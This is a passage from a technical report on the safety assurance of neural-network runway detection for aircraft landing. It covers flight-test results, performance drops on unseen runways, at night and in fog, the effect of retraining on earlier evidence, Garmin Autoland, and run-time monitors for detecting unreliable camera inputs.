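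| Vero Beach 12R | none | 3 |

On the first approach to Sebastian, guidance began 1.9 nautical miles out and mostly stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track, which was uncertain by about 10 m. All three approaches to Vero Beach 12R also went well, despite severe glare. Two of the four approaches to 12L failed. A parallel runway came into view first, and the system never tracked the right one.

The published accounts of these two failures conflict. According to the main text, the system detected that its estimates were very uncertain and gave no guidance. According to captions in the appendix, which seem to describe the same two approaches under the wrong flight number, it tracked something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. For a safety assessment, whether the system gave no guidance or wrong guidance matters more than how many times it failed.

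The flights also exposed several errors that had little to do with unfamiliar runways:

- The system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.
- It lost the runway for a few seconds in hard turns, because the onboard computer could run the network that finds runways only every 1.4 seconds.
- At Vero Beach 12R, it underestimated distance and height because the database had the runway's width slightly wrong.

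In a camera image, a narrow runway nearby looks the same as a wide one further away, so if the database width is 5% too small, every estimated distance and height is also 5% too small. The estimated angle of the descent path is still correct. A good result at one airport therefore carries over to another only if the database is equally accurate there.

The second flight continued past sunset, beyond the declared limits. As the light faded, the distance at which guidance began fell from about 1.4 nautical miles but stayed above 1 nautical mile. FAA pilots reported that in the evening they could see the runway when the system did not detect it. On the last landing, the system gave no guidance. Daedalean had not finished its monitor for unfamiliar images and left it off during the tests.

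Both flights took place on one day along a flat coast, and the account mentions no rain, fog or snow. Balduzzi and colleagues judged that the system performed well. Daedalean's press release, published by AVweb as *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), added that the system had detected a runway it was not trained on from almost 5 km away. That is a good range, but it doesn't show how often the calculated position would be wrong at other airports.

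Two failures in seven attempts at Vero Beach are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 5% to 66%. Stored images allow a clearer comparison. Partway through the second network's training, Balduzzi and colleagues measured its errors on several sets of about 2,000 images held out of the training data. The table covers one of the network's six outputs, the distance in the image from the vanishing point to the runway threshold. The last column gives the share of errors smaller than the standard deviation the network predicted for them. If the predicted standard deviations are right and the errors follow a bell curve, this share should be about 68%.

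| Images | Median error (pixels) | 95% of errors below (pixels) | Errors within the predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from the training flights | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| New approaches, Buochs | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| New approaches, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| New approaches, Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

On unseen runways, the median error was eleven times as large as on random images from familiar flights, and the predicted uncertainty did not grow enough to reflect this. That is a serious weakness in any design that uses the predicted uncertainty to weight measurements or reject bad ones. At Brno, the network had trained on other approaches to the same runway, yet its uncertainty estimate was almost as poor as on unseen runways. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the model had memorised some aspects of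 the training runways. They proposed adding more runways, simplifying the model or altering the training images more strongly.

### From synthetic to real images, and from day to night

Synthetic test images can make a network look better than it is. In the Daedalean project, the median error of the same output was 0.8 pixels on synthetic images, which was half the median error on random real images. On synthetic images, 95% of the errors were below 7.1 pixels, compared with 18.3 pixels on the real ones. Part of the difference probably comes from the labels, which are exact for rendered images, while people marked the real ones by hand.

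*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), a study involving Airbus and French research institutions, tested detectors on real images only. The test set had 200 daylight and 200 night images from eight airports that appeared in none of the training sets. One detector trained on 1,000 real daylight images from 19 other airports. Another trained on 10,000 images from the X-Plane simulator, half of them at night, and others trained on a mix of real and simulated images. None trained on real night images. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the runways, raises fewer false alarms and draws boxes that fit more closely.

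| Training images | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| Real daylight | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with an extra step to align real and synthetic features | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The detector trained on real daylight images lost about three quarters of its score at night. An applicant who had tested it only by day would not have seen this drop. At night, a runway keeps its shape but appears mostly as rows of lights, so its texture and colour no longer help.

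Adding real daylight images to the synthetic set raised the daytime score by about nine points but the night score by only 0.2, so the real images helped almost only in the condition they showed. Synthetic night images probably explain much of the improvement at night, but Chigot and colleagues report no night score for a detector trained on synthetic daylight alone, so the exact contribution of the night images is unclear. Even the best detector scored about 24 points lower at night than by day. Some of that gap may be because night images are harder, and a detector trained on real night images would help to show how much.

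These scores measure how well a box fits around the runway, and fitting the box is only the first stage of finding the aircraft's position. A test on eight airports is also far too small to estimate a failure rate. It can show that a shift causes a large drop in performance, but not that a remedy has made the function safe.

Training a detector on images from varied sources seems to help it handle images from an unfamiliar one. Bougacha and colleagues took about 110,000 synthetic images from five sources, kept half the airports for testing, and trained eleven otherwise identical detectors. Five used one source each, five used all but one, and one used all five. The detector trained on every source did best on average, and those missing one source came close. Among the single-source detectors, the one trained on Google Earth Studio did best on other sources. Bougacha and colleagues relate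 this to the tool's combination of satellite pictures and three-dimensional buildings. But every image was synthetic and showed fine weather, so the comparison doesn't measure how much performance the detectors would lose with a real camera or in rain.

### From clear air to fog

Weather also varies in strength, and a detector's performance need not decline evenly as conditions worsen. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) added synthetic fog at ten densities to video of drones filmed from the ground, changing nothing else. A detector trained on clear images lost most of its accuracy between light and moderate fog. In the thickest fog, its score was 96% lower than in clear air, mainly because it missed drones or detected them with low confidence.

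Tests in only clear air and thick fog would not have shown where the collapse began. A second detector, with foggy images added to its training, coped with denser fog but still collapsed in the thickest. The figures do not apply to runways, because a drone is a small object against the sky and a runway is a large one on the ground, but the risk of a steep drop within a narrow range of visibility applies to both. An applicant should therefore test a runway camera at several fog densities and look for the drop, instead of treating all fog as one category.

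### Large pre-trained vision models

A possible remedy is to take a model already trained on a huge and varied collection of images and train it further on the smaller set available for runways. Chigot and colleagues did this on a modest scale, starting with a detector trained to find everyday objects in COCO, a public set of real photographs. They suggest that this earlier training explains why a detector then trained only on synthetic runway images did as well on real daylight images as one trained on real runway images. This is a plausible guess, since they did not test a detector without the earlier training.

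Evidence on much larger pre-trained models comes mainly from other tasks. *DINO-VO* (2025) describes a system that estimates a camera's motion from successive images using DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision model. A separate network, trained on the TartanAir data set, matched features between images. With DINOv2's features alone, the system did significantly worse on sequences from outside that data set. The suspected cause was that the matching network had learned to exploit peculiarities of the DINOv2 features in its training set. Adding another network that captures fine geometric detail solved the problem.

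A runway detector would need a similar final stage, trained on far fewer images than the large model, and this stage could lose the generality of the large model's features. Fine geometry also matters a great deal, because the calculated position depends on it. Large pre-trained models may still reduce the drop in performance on unseen runways or at night. A fair test would compare such a model with a conventional detector on the same real images, and would measure errors in corners and position as well as in bounding boxes.

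### Why results for single conditions do not add up

The broad domain adds five factors, whose values can be combined in 6,000 ways. An applicant who starts from one baseline and changes one factor at a time tests only 26 of these combinations. For the rest, the applicant has to assume that the factors' separate effects combine in some simple way.

Haze shows how that can go wrong. It reduces the contrast of an object at distance d to roughly

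$$C(d) = C_0\, e^{-3d/V}$$

with C₀ the contrast in clear air and V the visibility. Suppose visibility falls from 8 km to 4 km. At 0.3 nautical miles, a runway's contrast drops only from 81% to 66% of its clear-air value. At 2 nautical miles, it drops from 25% to 6%. A test at short range would therefore greatly understate the effect at long range. If the runway is also backlit by a low sun, the contrast is lower to begin with, and the same haze may push it below what the detector needs.

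Other interactions depend on which features the network uses. By day, a few drops on the lens may do little harm because most of the runway's outline stays visible. At night, the outline consists of small lights, and each drop can smear several of them together. Tests with a wet lens by day and a clean lens at night would not reveal this problem. The Vero Beach failures also involved two conditions at once. The runway was new to the system and a parallel runway was in view, so the flights can't separate the effects of the two.

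Some interactions help. For example, a cleared runway may stand out better in a snowy field than in brown grass. But an applicant can't count on this without testing it, especially when the failure condition is severe.

### Retraining reopens earlier evidence

If the model stays the same, results from the old conditions remain valid for those conditions. Suppose new conditions make up a share s of all approaches in the enlarged domain. The overall failure rate is then

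$$P = (1-s)\,P_{\text{old}} + s\,P_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose 300,000 approaches without a failure have bounded the failure rate in the original conditions at 10⁻⁵, and the applicant wants to add light rain, which occurs on 1% of approaches. Without any tests in rain, the overall failure rate could be as high as about 1%. To show that rain adds no more than 10⁻⁵ to the overall rate, the applicant has to bound the failure rate in rain at 10⁻³, which takes about 3,000 approaches in rain without a failure. That is a small addition to the original 300,000, but a regulator may not accept one failure per thousand approaches in rain.

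This calculation no longer applies if the model has to change, which it usually does. In Chigot and colleagues' experiment, the detector trained on real daylight images was nearly useless at night, and more testing could not have made it acceptable there. Retraining resets the count of failure-free approaches to zero, even for conditions the old model handled well.

Retraining on new conditions sometimes worsens performance in the old ones and sometimes improves it. In the drone experiment, training on fog reduced accuracy in clear air by 9.1%. When Chigot and colleagues trained a detector only on synthetic images, replacing half the daylight images with night ones lowered its daytime score from 59.0 to 57.6, perhaps because it had fewer daylight examples. With real images mixed in, the same replacement raised the daytime score from 65.3 to 66.8. In Bougacha and colleagues' comparison, the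 detector trained on all five sources was best on average, but one trained without Google Earth Studio beat it on images from Microsoft's Flight Simulator. A developer can't predict from the type of change alone whether performance in the old conditions will improve or worsen.

A lower overall failure rate can also hide new failures. Suppose the old model fails on 50 of 10,000 test approaches and the new one fails on 30. The new model may have fixed 40 of the old failures and introduced 20 new ones, some of them in clear daylight, a condition the old model was already approved for. Developers should compare the two models approach by approach.

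If the applicant has recorded the camera images from every approach, it can recover some of the old evidence by running the new model on them on the ground. At six images a second, 300,000 approaches of 90 seconds give 162 million images. A thousand computers, each processing ten images a second, would finish in about four and a half hours. With the Daedalean camera and one byte per pixel, the recordings would take up about two petabytes, which is expensive but feasible to store.

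Recordings of old flights, however, show only the path that the aircraft actually flew. If the new model would have steered it slightly to one side, the recording doesn't contain the image that the camera would have captured next. Like any reused test set, the recordings also lose value each time developers use them to choose or correct a model, so each new version should be tested on some that the developers have not seen.

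Another option is to leave the daylight model unchanged and train a separate one for the night. The daylight evidence then still applies, as long as the aircraft always selects the right model. That selection also needs assurance, and twilight is difficult because it may suit neither model. In the Florida tests, the system's range shrank gradually as the light faded, so there was no obvious moment to switch.

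### Expanding the domain in steps

These difficulties make it attractive to start with a narrow domain, collect data in service and extend the approval gradually. Bougacha and colleagues plan to extend their data set to clouds, night and different seasons, which they hope will support "gradually tightening assurance arguments" as the domain grows. They have not yet tried this approach through a series of approvals.

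The main advantage of this approach is that ordinary flights supply real images from the actual camera, including the effects of unlisted factors. A fleet of 1,500 light aircraft, each landing 200 times a year, would record 300,000 approaches annually, enough to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per approach if none of them failed. The function could also run in conditions it isn't approved for, such as rain or night, while the crew ignores its output and lands by other means. Developers would then get data on those conditions before anyone relied on the function in them. If the first approved role is only to advise a pilot in clear weather, early mistakes also do less damage.

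But that fleet would still supply little data on rare conditions, where data matters most. A condition met on one approach in 1,000 would appear 300 times a year, and one met on one in 100,000 would appear only three times. Pilots of light aircraft also tend to avoid bad weather, which reduces these numbers further. Years of clean daylight approaches do not make up for this shortage, because they contain no information about snow at night.

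Recordings also need correct labels. Errors can be detected only if a source more accurate than the camera gives the aircraft's true position. Chigot and colleagues labelled their real images automatically from GPS positions, and they warn that poor calibration or cloud in front of the runway can make such labels wrong. For example, a label may mark a runway that is hidden by cloud. Such cases are most common in the bad weather that an applicant wants to add. Labelling by people helps with visibility but is slow, and pilots may correct a bad guidance signal without reporting it.

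A narrow domain has another cost, which is that the aircraft leaves it more often. Let w be the share of approaches inside the domain, m the chance that nobody and nothing notices an exit, and q the failure rate outside. Unnoticed exits then add

$$P_{\text{exit}} = (1-w)\,m\,q$$

to the failure rate. Suppose that monitoring misses 1% of exits and that the function fails on 10% of approaches outside its domain. A broad domain that covers 99% of approaches adds 10⁻⁵. A narrow one that covers 60% adds 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is 40 times as much. To bring it down to 10⁻⁵, monitoring could miss only one exit in 4,000. Narrowing the domain makes the model easier to test but puts more of the burden on detecting the exit.

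The model keeps detecting runways outside the boundary of its training domain. Bougacha and colleagues' detector, trained only on runways inside the cone, still reported 4,632 of the 8,178 test runways in the margin just outside it. They see this as a sign of good generalisation, which it is for performance. But if the evidence for a function covers only the cone, the function can still give plausible answers where that evidence no longer applies.

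Applicants have less to prove if they choose limits that other equipment can check. That equipment can calculate the sun's height from the time and the aircraft's position, and can check the runway against an approved list. Visibility is harder to check because an airport's weather report may be old or may not describe the view along the approach. Glare, a dirty lens and a repainted threshold are visible only in the image. A good first domain would therefore use limits such as sun height and approved runways wherever possible, even if they exclude some approaches that the model could handle.

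Each further step then has to cover the new condition and its combinations with earlier ones. A team that adds night after rain must also test rain at night, and a retrained model has to pass the daylight and rain tests again. Stepwise expansion spreads this work over time and offsets part of it with useful service, but it does not reduce the total much.

### Certified automatic landing and learned vision products

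Automatic landing without a pilot is already approved on light aircraft. Garmin's Autoland takes over in an emergency, chooses an airport, lands and stops on the runway. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a pilot in distress can switch it on, and it can also activate itself when it senses erratic flying or after an emergency descent, if the pilot doesn't respond.

The first three aircraft types certified with Garmin Autoland, in 2020, were the Piper M600, the Daher TBM 940 and the Cirrus Vision Jet. EASA's *Emergency Autoland* also covers the TBM 940 certification. In August 2026, European, US and Brazilian regulators certified the Autoland-equipped Phenom 300EV (Daleo, 2026, *Embraer's Autoland-Equipped Phenom 300EV Obtains Triple Certification*). In September, AirPro News reported that EASA and the FAA had certified the system for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO (*EASA and FAA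 Certify Safety Autoland for Pilatus PC-12 PRO*, 2026). The FAA approved it for the Epic E1000 AX on 30 September (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX Turboprop*). About 1,700 aircraft now carry Autoland, according to a Garmin figure cited in Fliegerfaust's *Garmin Autoland system*.

Autoland uses GPS guidance rather than a camera to find the runway. The chosen runway must have a GPS approach with sideways and vertical guidance, according to Garmin's announcement, published by AviationPros as *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*. The required equipment listed in Plane & Pilot's *Garmin Autoland* includes an autopilot, automatic throttle, electronically controlled brakes and a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground.

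This difference explains why the approvals do not settle the question of camera perception. A satellite position means the same thing at every airport, by day or night, in snow or in glare. Its errors have known physical causes, and engineers have long-established methods for bounding them. The runway's appearance does not affect the calculation, so Garmin did not have to show that the system recognises every kind of runway, but a camera-based function depends on that recognition.

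Autoland is also meant for emergencies. When the only pilot is incapacitated, the alternative is probably a crash, so even an imperfect landing system greatly improves the odds. A function that guides healthy crews on every flight has to be safer than a normal landing. Fliegerfaust describes Autoland as a tightly bounded emergency mode that has difficulty with other traffic, closed runways and new instructions from air traffic control. Autoland is good evidence that regulators will approve automatic landing when navigation uses established methods.

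The learned vision products closest to approval in 2025, Daedalean's PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters, had a different task. They detect other traffic, including drones, birds and balloons, and show it to the pilot. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, which draws on information from the company, reported that Daedalean was seeking approval at development assurance level C. Regulators had completed two of four planned audits, and the company expected certification by the end of 2025. It is unclear whether either product has since been certified.

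Approval of the traffic-detection product would be an important precedent for learned components, but a limited one for landing. The product adds to what a pilot already sees, so the pilot can still find traffic it misses. Aircraft against the sky also look quite different from runways, so a low error rate in detecting aircraft gives little reason to expect a low rate in detecting runways.

In its more recent landing work, Daedalean ran flight tests with the equipment maker Moog on a Bell OH-58 helicopter. A printed pattern similar to a QR code marked each landing site. This marker removes most of the variation in appearance that makes runways difficult, because its geometry and contrast are known in advance. AIN reported that future versions would identify unmarked sites.

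Daedalean has also changed owners. AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) reported that the new owner would prioritize advanced uncrewed aircraft. When the purchase closed in January 2026, Destinus (2026) said Daedalean would continue to support civil aviation, including pilot assistance and safety-critical autonomy.

Airbus has worked for longer on the harder problem of letting aircraft land almost anywhere without navigation equipment on the ground. Airbus Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* describes a project with this aim, which used a neural network to find the runway from a test airliner. Later Airbus work by Chigot and colleagues, and by Fritsch and colleagues on runway edge lines, reports measurements on test images from a limited number of airports. These are research results, and getting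 a function approved would also require evidence on position errors, rare conditions and complete approaches.

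## Detecting inputs the model was not built for

An aircraft with a narrow declared domain often leaves it, and the declaration may omit some conditions that can mislead a camera, such as glare across the runway threshold. A run-time monitor checks a function's inputs, internal states or outputs during flight and rejects those that appear unreliable. The safety it adds depends on what it is designed to detect and how often it is wrong.

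### Outside the domain, unfamiliar or wrong

A monitor can ask whether the aircraft is outside the declared domain, whether the image is unlike the training data, or whether the model's output is wrong. Dario and colleagues sort monitors by these questions, which separate research communities had mostly studied in isolation. Three approaches show how the answers can differ:

| Approach | Outside the domain? | Unlike the training data? | Output wrong? |
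|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft yaws 12°, past the limit of 10°. Many training images show such angles, and the network finds the corners. | Yes | No | No |
| In clear daylight, the aircraft approaches a desert runway with standard markings. No training image shows a desert, but the network finds the corners. | No | Yes | No |
| On an ordinary approach to a familiar kind of runway, tyre marks hide part of the threshold, and the network places it too far along. | No | No | Yes |

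Only the last approach is dangerous, and neither a domain check nor a check for unfamiliar images would detect it. On the other two, such a check would discard a correct answer. Discarding it can still be reasonable, because the safety evidence doesn't cover those conditions.

Whether the output is wrong is the most important question for safety, but also the hardest to answer. Nobody on board knows the true position of the corners, so a monitor can only look for signs of an error. The other two questions are easier, and answering them helps to the extent that errors are more common outside the domain or on unfamiliar images.

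The research literature does not clearly distinguish detecting unusual inputs from detecting model errors. Most methods called "out-of-distribution detectors" use the model's internal values or outputs, so an alarm may mean that the image is unusual or that the model has made an error on an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues therefore class these methods as monitors of the model's errors.

### Checks on measured parameters

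The simplest monitor compares measured values with the declared limits. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested one at DLR on an unmanned six-rotor aircraft standing in for an air taxi whose camera has to find people on the landing pad. The network's domain allowed heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s, a camera within 10° of vertical, and certain areas of one airfield. The monitor calculated height above ground by subtracting the terrain map's elevation from the altitude given by satellite navigation. Restricting the area also kept trees, streets and houses out of the picture, so the position check partly replaced a check on the image.

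The team flew twelve times, mostly over mannequins, and deliberately broke the limits on some flights, for example by flying at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45°. In 587 randomly chosen images, which the team labelled, 74% of the network's detections were correct and it found 51% of the mannequins. In the images taken inside the limits, 96% of its detections were correct and it found 87% of the mannequins. The limits clearly separate good conditions from bad ones, although the size of the improvement depends on how often and how far the team flew outside them, and the network still missed about one mannequin in eight inside them. The monitor showed warnings to an operator and did not yet control the autopilot.

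These checks are fixed rules that conventional software can run, so they are the easiest monitors to verify. But they need an instrument for every parameter. Dario and colleagues could check only the landing cone, because their images came with no record of the weather. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes work in progress on deriving both test scenarios and a monitor from one formal description of the domain, with simulated rain, snow and fog. On the aircraft, such a monitor would still need to measure how hard it is raining in front of the camera.

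### Checks on the image

Where no instrument exists, a monitor can calculate properties of the image itself. For their runway network, Balduzzi and colleagues give sample requirements of average brightness between 30 and 140, contrast between 25 and 95, and sharpness of at least 4.5. Developers can also take the limits from the training images, for instance by rejecting any value more extreme than 99% of those seen in training.

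Separate limits miss unusual combinations. DLR therefore also used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how properties vary together:

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here z is the list of properties for one image, μ their average over the training images, and Σ their covariance. Suppose brightness and saturation have a correlation of 0.9 in training. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average in one and 1.5 below in the other passes the separate check on each property, but its distance is 6.7, far outside the usual range.

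On their last flight, Torens and colleagues covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so a monitor using only those three properties would have missed the fault. The share of the picture made up of edges never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 on flights inside the domain. A threshold between these values would have separated the two groups perfectly, but the team knew where to set it only after taping the lens.

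Cima and colleagues explain why a check can miss an unfamiliar image. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and any practical check reduces them to a few values. If those values are unfamiliar, so is the image, but an unfamiliar image can still have ordinary values. For example, a reflection that hides a runway corner can go undetected because, at 40 pixels across, it covers only about 0.1% of a 1,024-pixel-square image. Calculating the values separately for each part of the image helps. Correcting the image beforehand can make detection worse, because a dark picture brightened by software passes the brightness check but may still lack the detail of one taken in good light.

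An autoencoder learns for itself which features to keep. One network, f, compresses the image to a short list of numbers, and another, g, tries to rebuild the image from that list. Training minimises the difference on familiar images, and in flight the same difference serves as the alarm score:

$$r(x) = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2$$

The pair is expected to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. But the score adds up errors over the picture, so a small reflection again adds little to it. Fog removes detail, which may make an image easier to rebuild, so the score could fall as visibility worsens.

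### Scores from the network

A network that sorts images into classes produces a raw score v for each class. The softmax function converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

A simple monitor rejects the answer if the highest p is too low. This works only if p is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. According to Cima and colleagues, researchers found in 2005 that neural networks were well calibrated, but later networks, which had more capacity and used newer training methods, were not. Developers can rescale p using validation images, but the correction applies only to similar images.

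Softmax also depends only on the differences between raw scores. If "runway" scores 12 and "background" 2, the confidence in a runway is 99.995%. If they score 2 and −8, it is exactly the same, although the network has responded much more weakly. The energy score keeps this information:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_j e^{v_j}$$

The energy is about −12 in the first case and −2 in the second. Familiar images tend to have lower energy, so the monitor rejects images whose energy exceeds a threshold. Neither score helps if an unfamiliar object, such as a straight stretch of highway, produces as strong a response as a runway.

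Other monitors record the network's intermediate values, or features, for the training images and compare a new image's features with them. Some measure how far the new image lies from the training images, using either the Mahalanobis distance or the distance to the k-th nearest training image. A simpler method, the box monitor, sorts the recorded features into groups and stores the lowest and highest value of each feature in each group. These ranges define a box for each group, and the monitor rejects a new image that falls outside every box. All of these monitors depend on the network representing an unfamiliar image differently from the training images, which it may not do for a highway that it confuses with a runway.

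Developers can also train several networks and compare their answers. For M networks that each predict a value μ_m with standard deviation σ_m, the combined variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

The first term is the noise that the networks predict, and the second is the disagreement among their predictions. If four networks place the threshold at pixel rows 99, 100, 100 and 101, the standard deviation of their predictions is less than a pixel. If they place it at 90, 100, 110 and 120, the standard deviation is 11 pixels, which suggests that training did not determine the answer for this kind of image.

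Balduzzi and colleagues built such a monitor for the network that estimates the runway's outline. The monitor used four networks with the same design that differed only in their random starting values. The alarm score was the size of their combined covariance matrix, with each entry divided by its typical value in training. At the chosen threshold, the monitor accepted 96.4% of valid image crops, and 98.6% of the crops it accepted contained a runway. A looser threshold accepted 99.1% of valid crops, but only 87.6% of the accepted crops contained a runway. The valid crops the monitor rejected showed runways that were very far away, very close or hard to see.

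The only unfamiliar inputs in this test were crops without a runway, which the first network had cut out by mistake. Runways absent from the training data are harder to flag because they look much like the training images, and the project's own data showed that the predicted uncertainty on such runways grew far less than the error. The score also flags familiar but difficult images because it includes the predicted noise, so Balduzzi and colleagues suggest using only the disagreement between the networks. They had expected four such similar networks to disagree too little, but the combined uncertainty on familiar images was too large, which they thought might be a sign of unstable training.

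### The Stanford and Airbus consistency check

A network can also predict its own uncertainty, and a geometric check can then show whether the prediction is plausible. Valentin and colleagues, at Stanford and Airbus, combined these methods in a study of runway images.

Their network starts with a crop of 224 by 224 pixels around the runway. A standard pre-trained image network turns the crop into a coarse grid of features, and one added layer turns these into a heat map h for each of the four corners. A softmax over the grid cells converts each heat map into probabilities, and the corner's estimated position is the average of the cell positions, weighted by probability:

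$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{h_{ij}}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{h_{i'j'}}}, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, y_i$$

If two neighbouring cells share the probability equally, the estimate falls halfway between them, so the result can be much finer than the grid. Another small layer predicts a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one coordinate with true value y amounts to

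$$\frac{(y-\hat{y})^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma$$

The first term penalises confident errors and the second penalises unnecessary uncertainty. For an error of 2 pixels, the total is 2 if the network predicts σ = 1, about 1.2 if σ = 2, and about 1.5 if σ = 4. The total is lowest when σ equals the size of the error.

With three image networks, the mean error was 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels, compared with 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 for versions with a conventional final layer. All of them processed 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. For the smallest network, the predicted standard deviations were typically about 1 pixel and slightly too small, so Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

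They don't rely on these predictions alone, because the network can be confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images. Their check adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether all the measured distances fit one position. For the runway, the check works as follows:

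1. Solve for the aircraft pose that best fits the four predicted corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
2. Project the true runway corners back into the image from that pose.
3. Measure how far the projected corners lie from the predicted ones, and divide each difference by its predicted standard deviation.
4. Add up the squares, with a correction for how the pose adjusts to the errors, and reject the image if the total exceeds a threshold.

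The corners supply two more numbers than the pose needs, so if the errors follow the predicted bell curves, the total T follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The chance that a healthy image exceeds a threshold t is then

$$P(T > t) = e^{-t/2}$$

A false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of 9.2, and a rate of one in 100,000 requires 23. These rates are sensitive to how well the predicted uncertainties are calibrated. If the true errors are 20% larger than predicted, the threshold meant for 1% rejects about 4% of healthy images. If they are twice as large, it rejects 32%. If the predicted uncertainties are too large, the threshold rejects fewer healthy images but lets more faults through.

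On the validation images, the totals closely followed the theoretical curve. Valentin and colleagues then shifted all the predictions to imitate an error they had observed, in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The resulting totals were clearly separate from the healthy ones.

This is good evidence that the check detects one kind of large geometric error. It does not establish a detection rate for real faults, because all the faults were artificial and the same size. The researchers also picked the validation and training images at random from the same collection, so both sets probably show many of the same runways. Dario and colleagues, who used the same public data set, split the images by runway because images of one runway are too similar. Calibration on new runways could therefore be much worse. Valentin and colleagues call for further validation on real-world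 images.

The check also weakens when the corner errors are correlated, and it can't detect shifted corners that fit a different pose. For example, a network that mistakes a parallel runway of the same size for the correct one would pass. If the network places the near threshold 300 m too far along the runway, the mismatch is only a few pixels, so whether the check detects it would depend on the distance and the predicted uncertainty.

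### Three monitors on the same runway images

Dario and colleagues compared a domain check, an image-property monitor and a box monitor on the same detector. They trained a small YOLO network, a common type of fast object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew a box that overlapped the true one by less than 70%. By this strict standard, it was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

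The domain check used the aircraft's recorded position and attitude. The image-property monitor compared brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with limits taken from the training images. The box monitor used features from the network's last layer, recorded for correct detections only. The last column of the table is calculated from their results, and the other columns are shares of all test images.

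| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain check | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Box monitor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Domain check and box monitor | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

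Using all three monitors together reduced the error rate only from 20.2% to 17.7% among the images they accepted. The monitors rejected about half of the wrong answers, which Dario and colleagues emphasise as evidence that they complement one another, but they also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% of images at random would have removed about 41% of the wrong answers. Adding the image-property monitor to the other two caused many more rejections without making the accepted answers any more reliable.

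That comparison is a little unfair to the domain check, which is supposed to reject images outside the domain even when the detector gets them right. But the safety of the accepted answers is still a fair measure, and on these images it improved only a little. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability with the individual monitors is still too low for safety-critical use.

They then ran the image-property and box monitors on the degraded copies of the same images. The results below are converted to shares of the wrong and right answers:

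| Degradation | Detector wrong | Image properties: wrong / right answers rejected | Box monitor: wrong / right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Light sensor noise | 32% | 100% / almost 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Heavy sensor noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

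The image-property monitor flagged heavy fog and noise as unfamiliar, as intended. But it hardly distinguished the detector's correct outputs from its wrong ones, and it rejected nearly all the heavy-fog images that the detector had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues consider these rejections acceptable because such degradation is rare. In light fog and medium frosted blur, the monitor rejected correct outputs more often than wrong ones.

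The box monitor did best on ordinary images but failed under heavy noise, where it rejected 6% of the wrong answers and 46% of the right ones. This is probably because it checks the features of each detected runway, so it may have nothing to check when noise makes the detector miss the runway. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and using the box monitor on the rest.

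### Alarms when unfamiliar approaches are rare

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar conditions were rare. Suppose 0.1% of approaches are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them but also raises an alarm on 5% of familiar approaches. Out of 100,000 approaches:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

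The share of alarms that are correct is

$$P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 1.9\%$$

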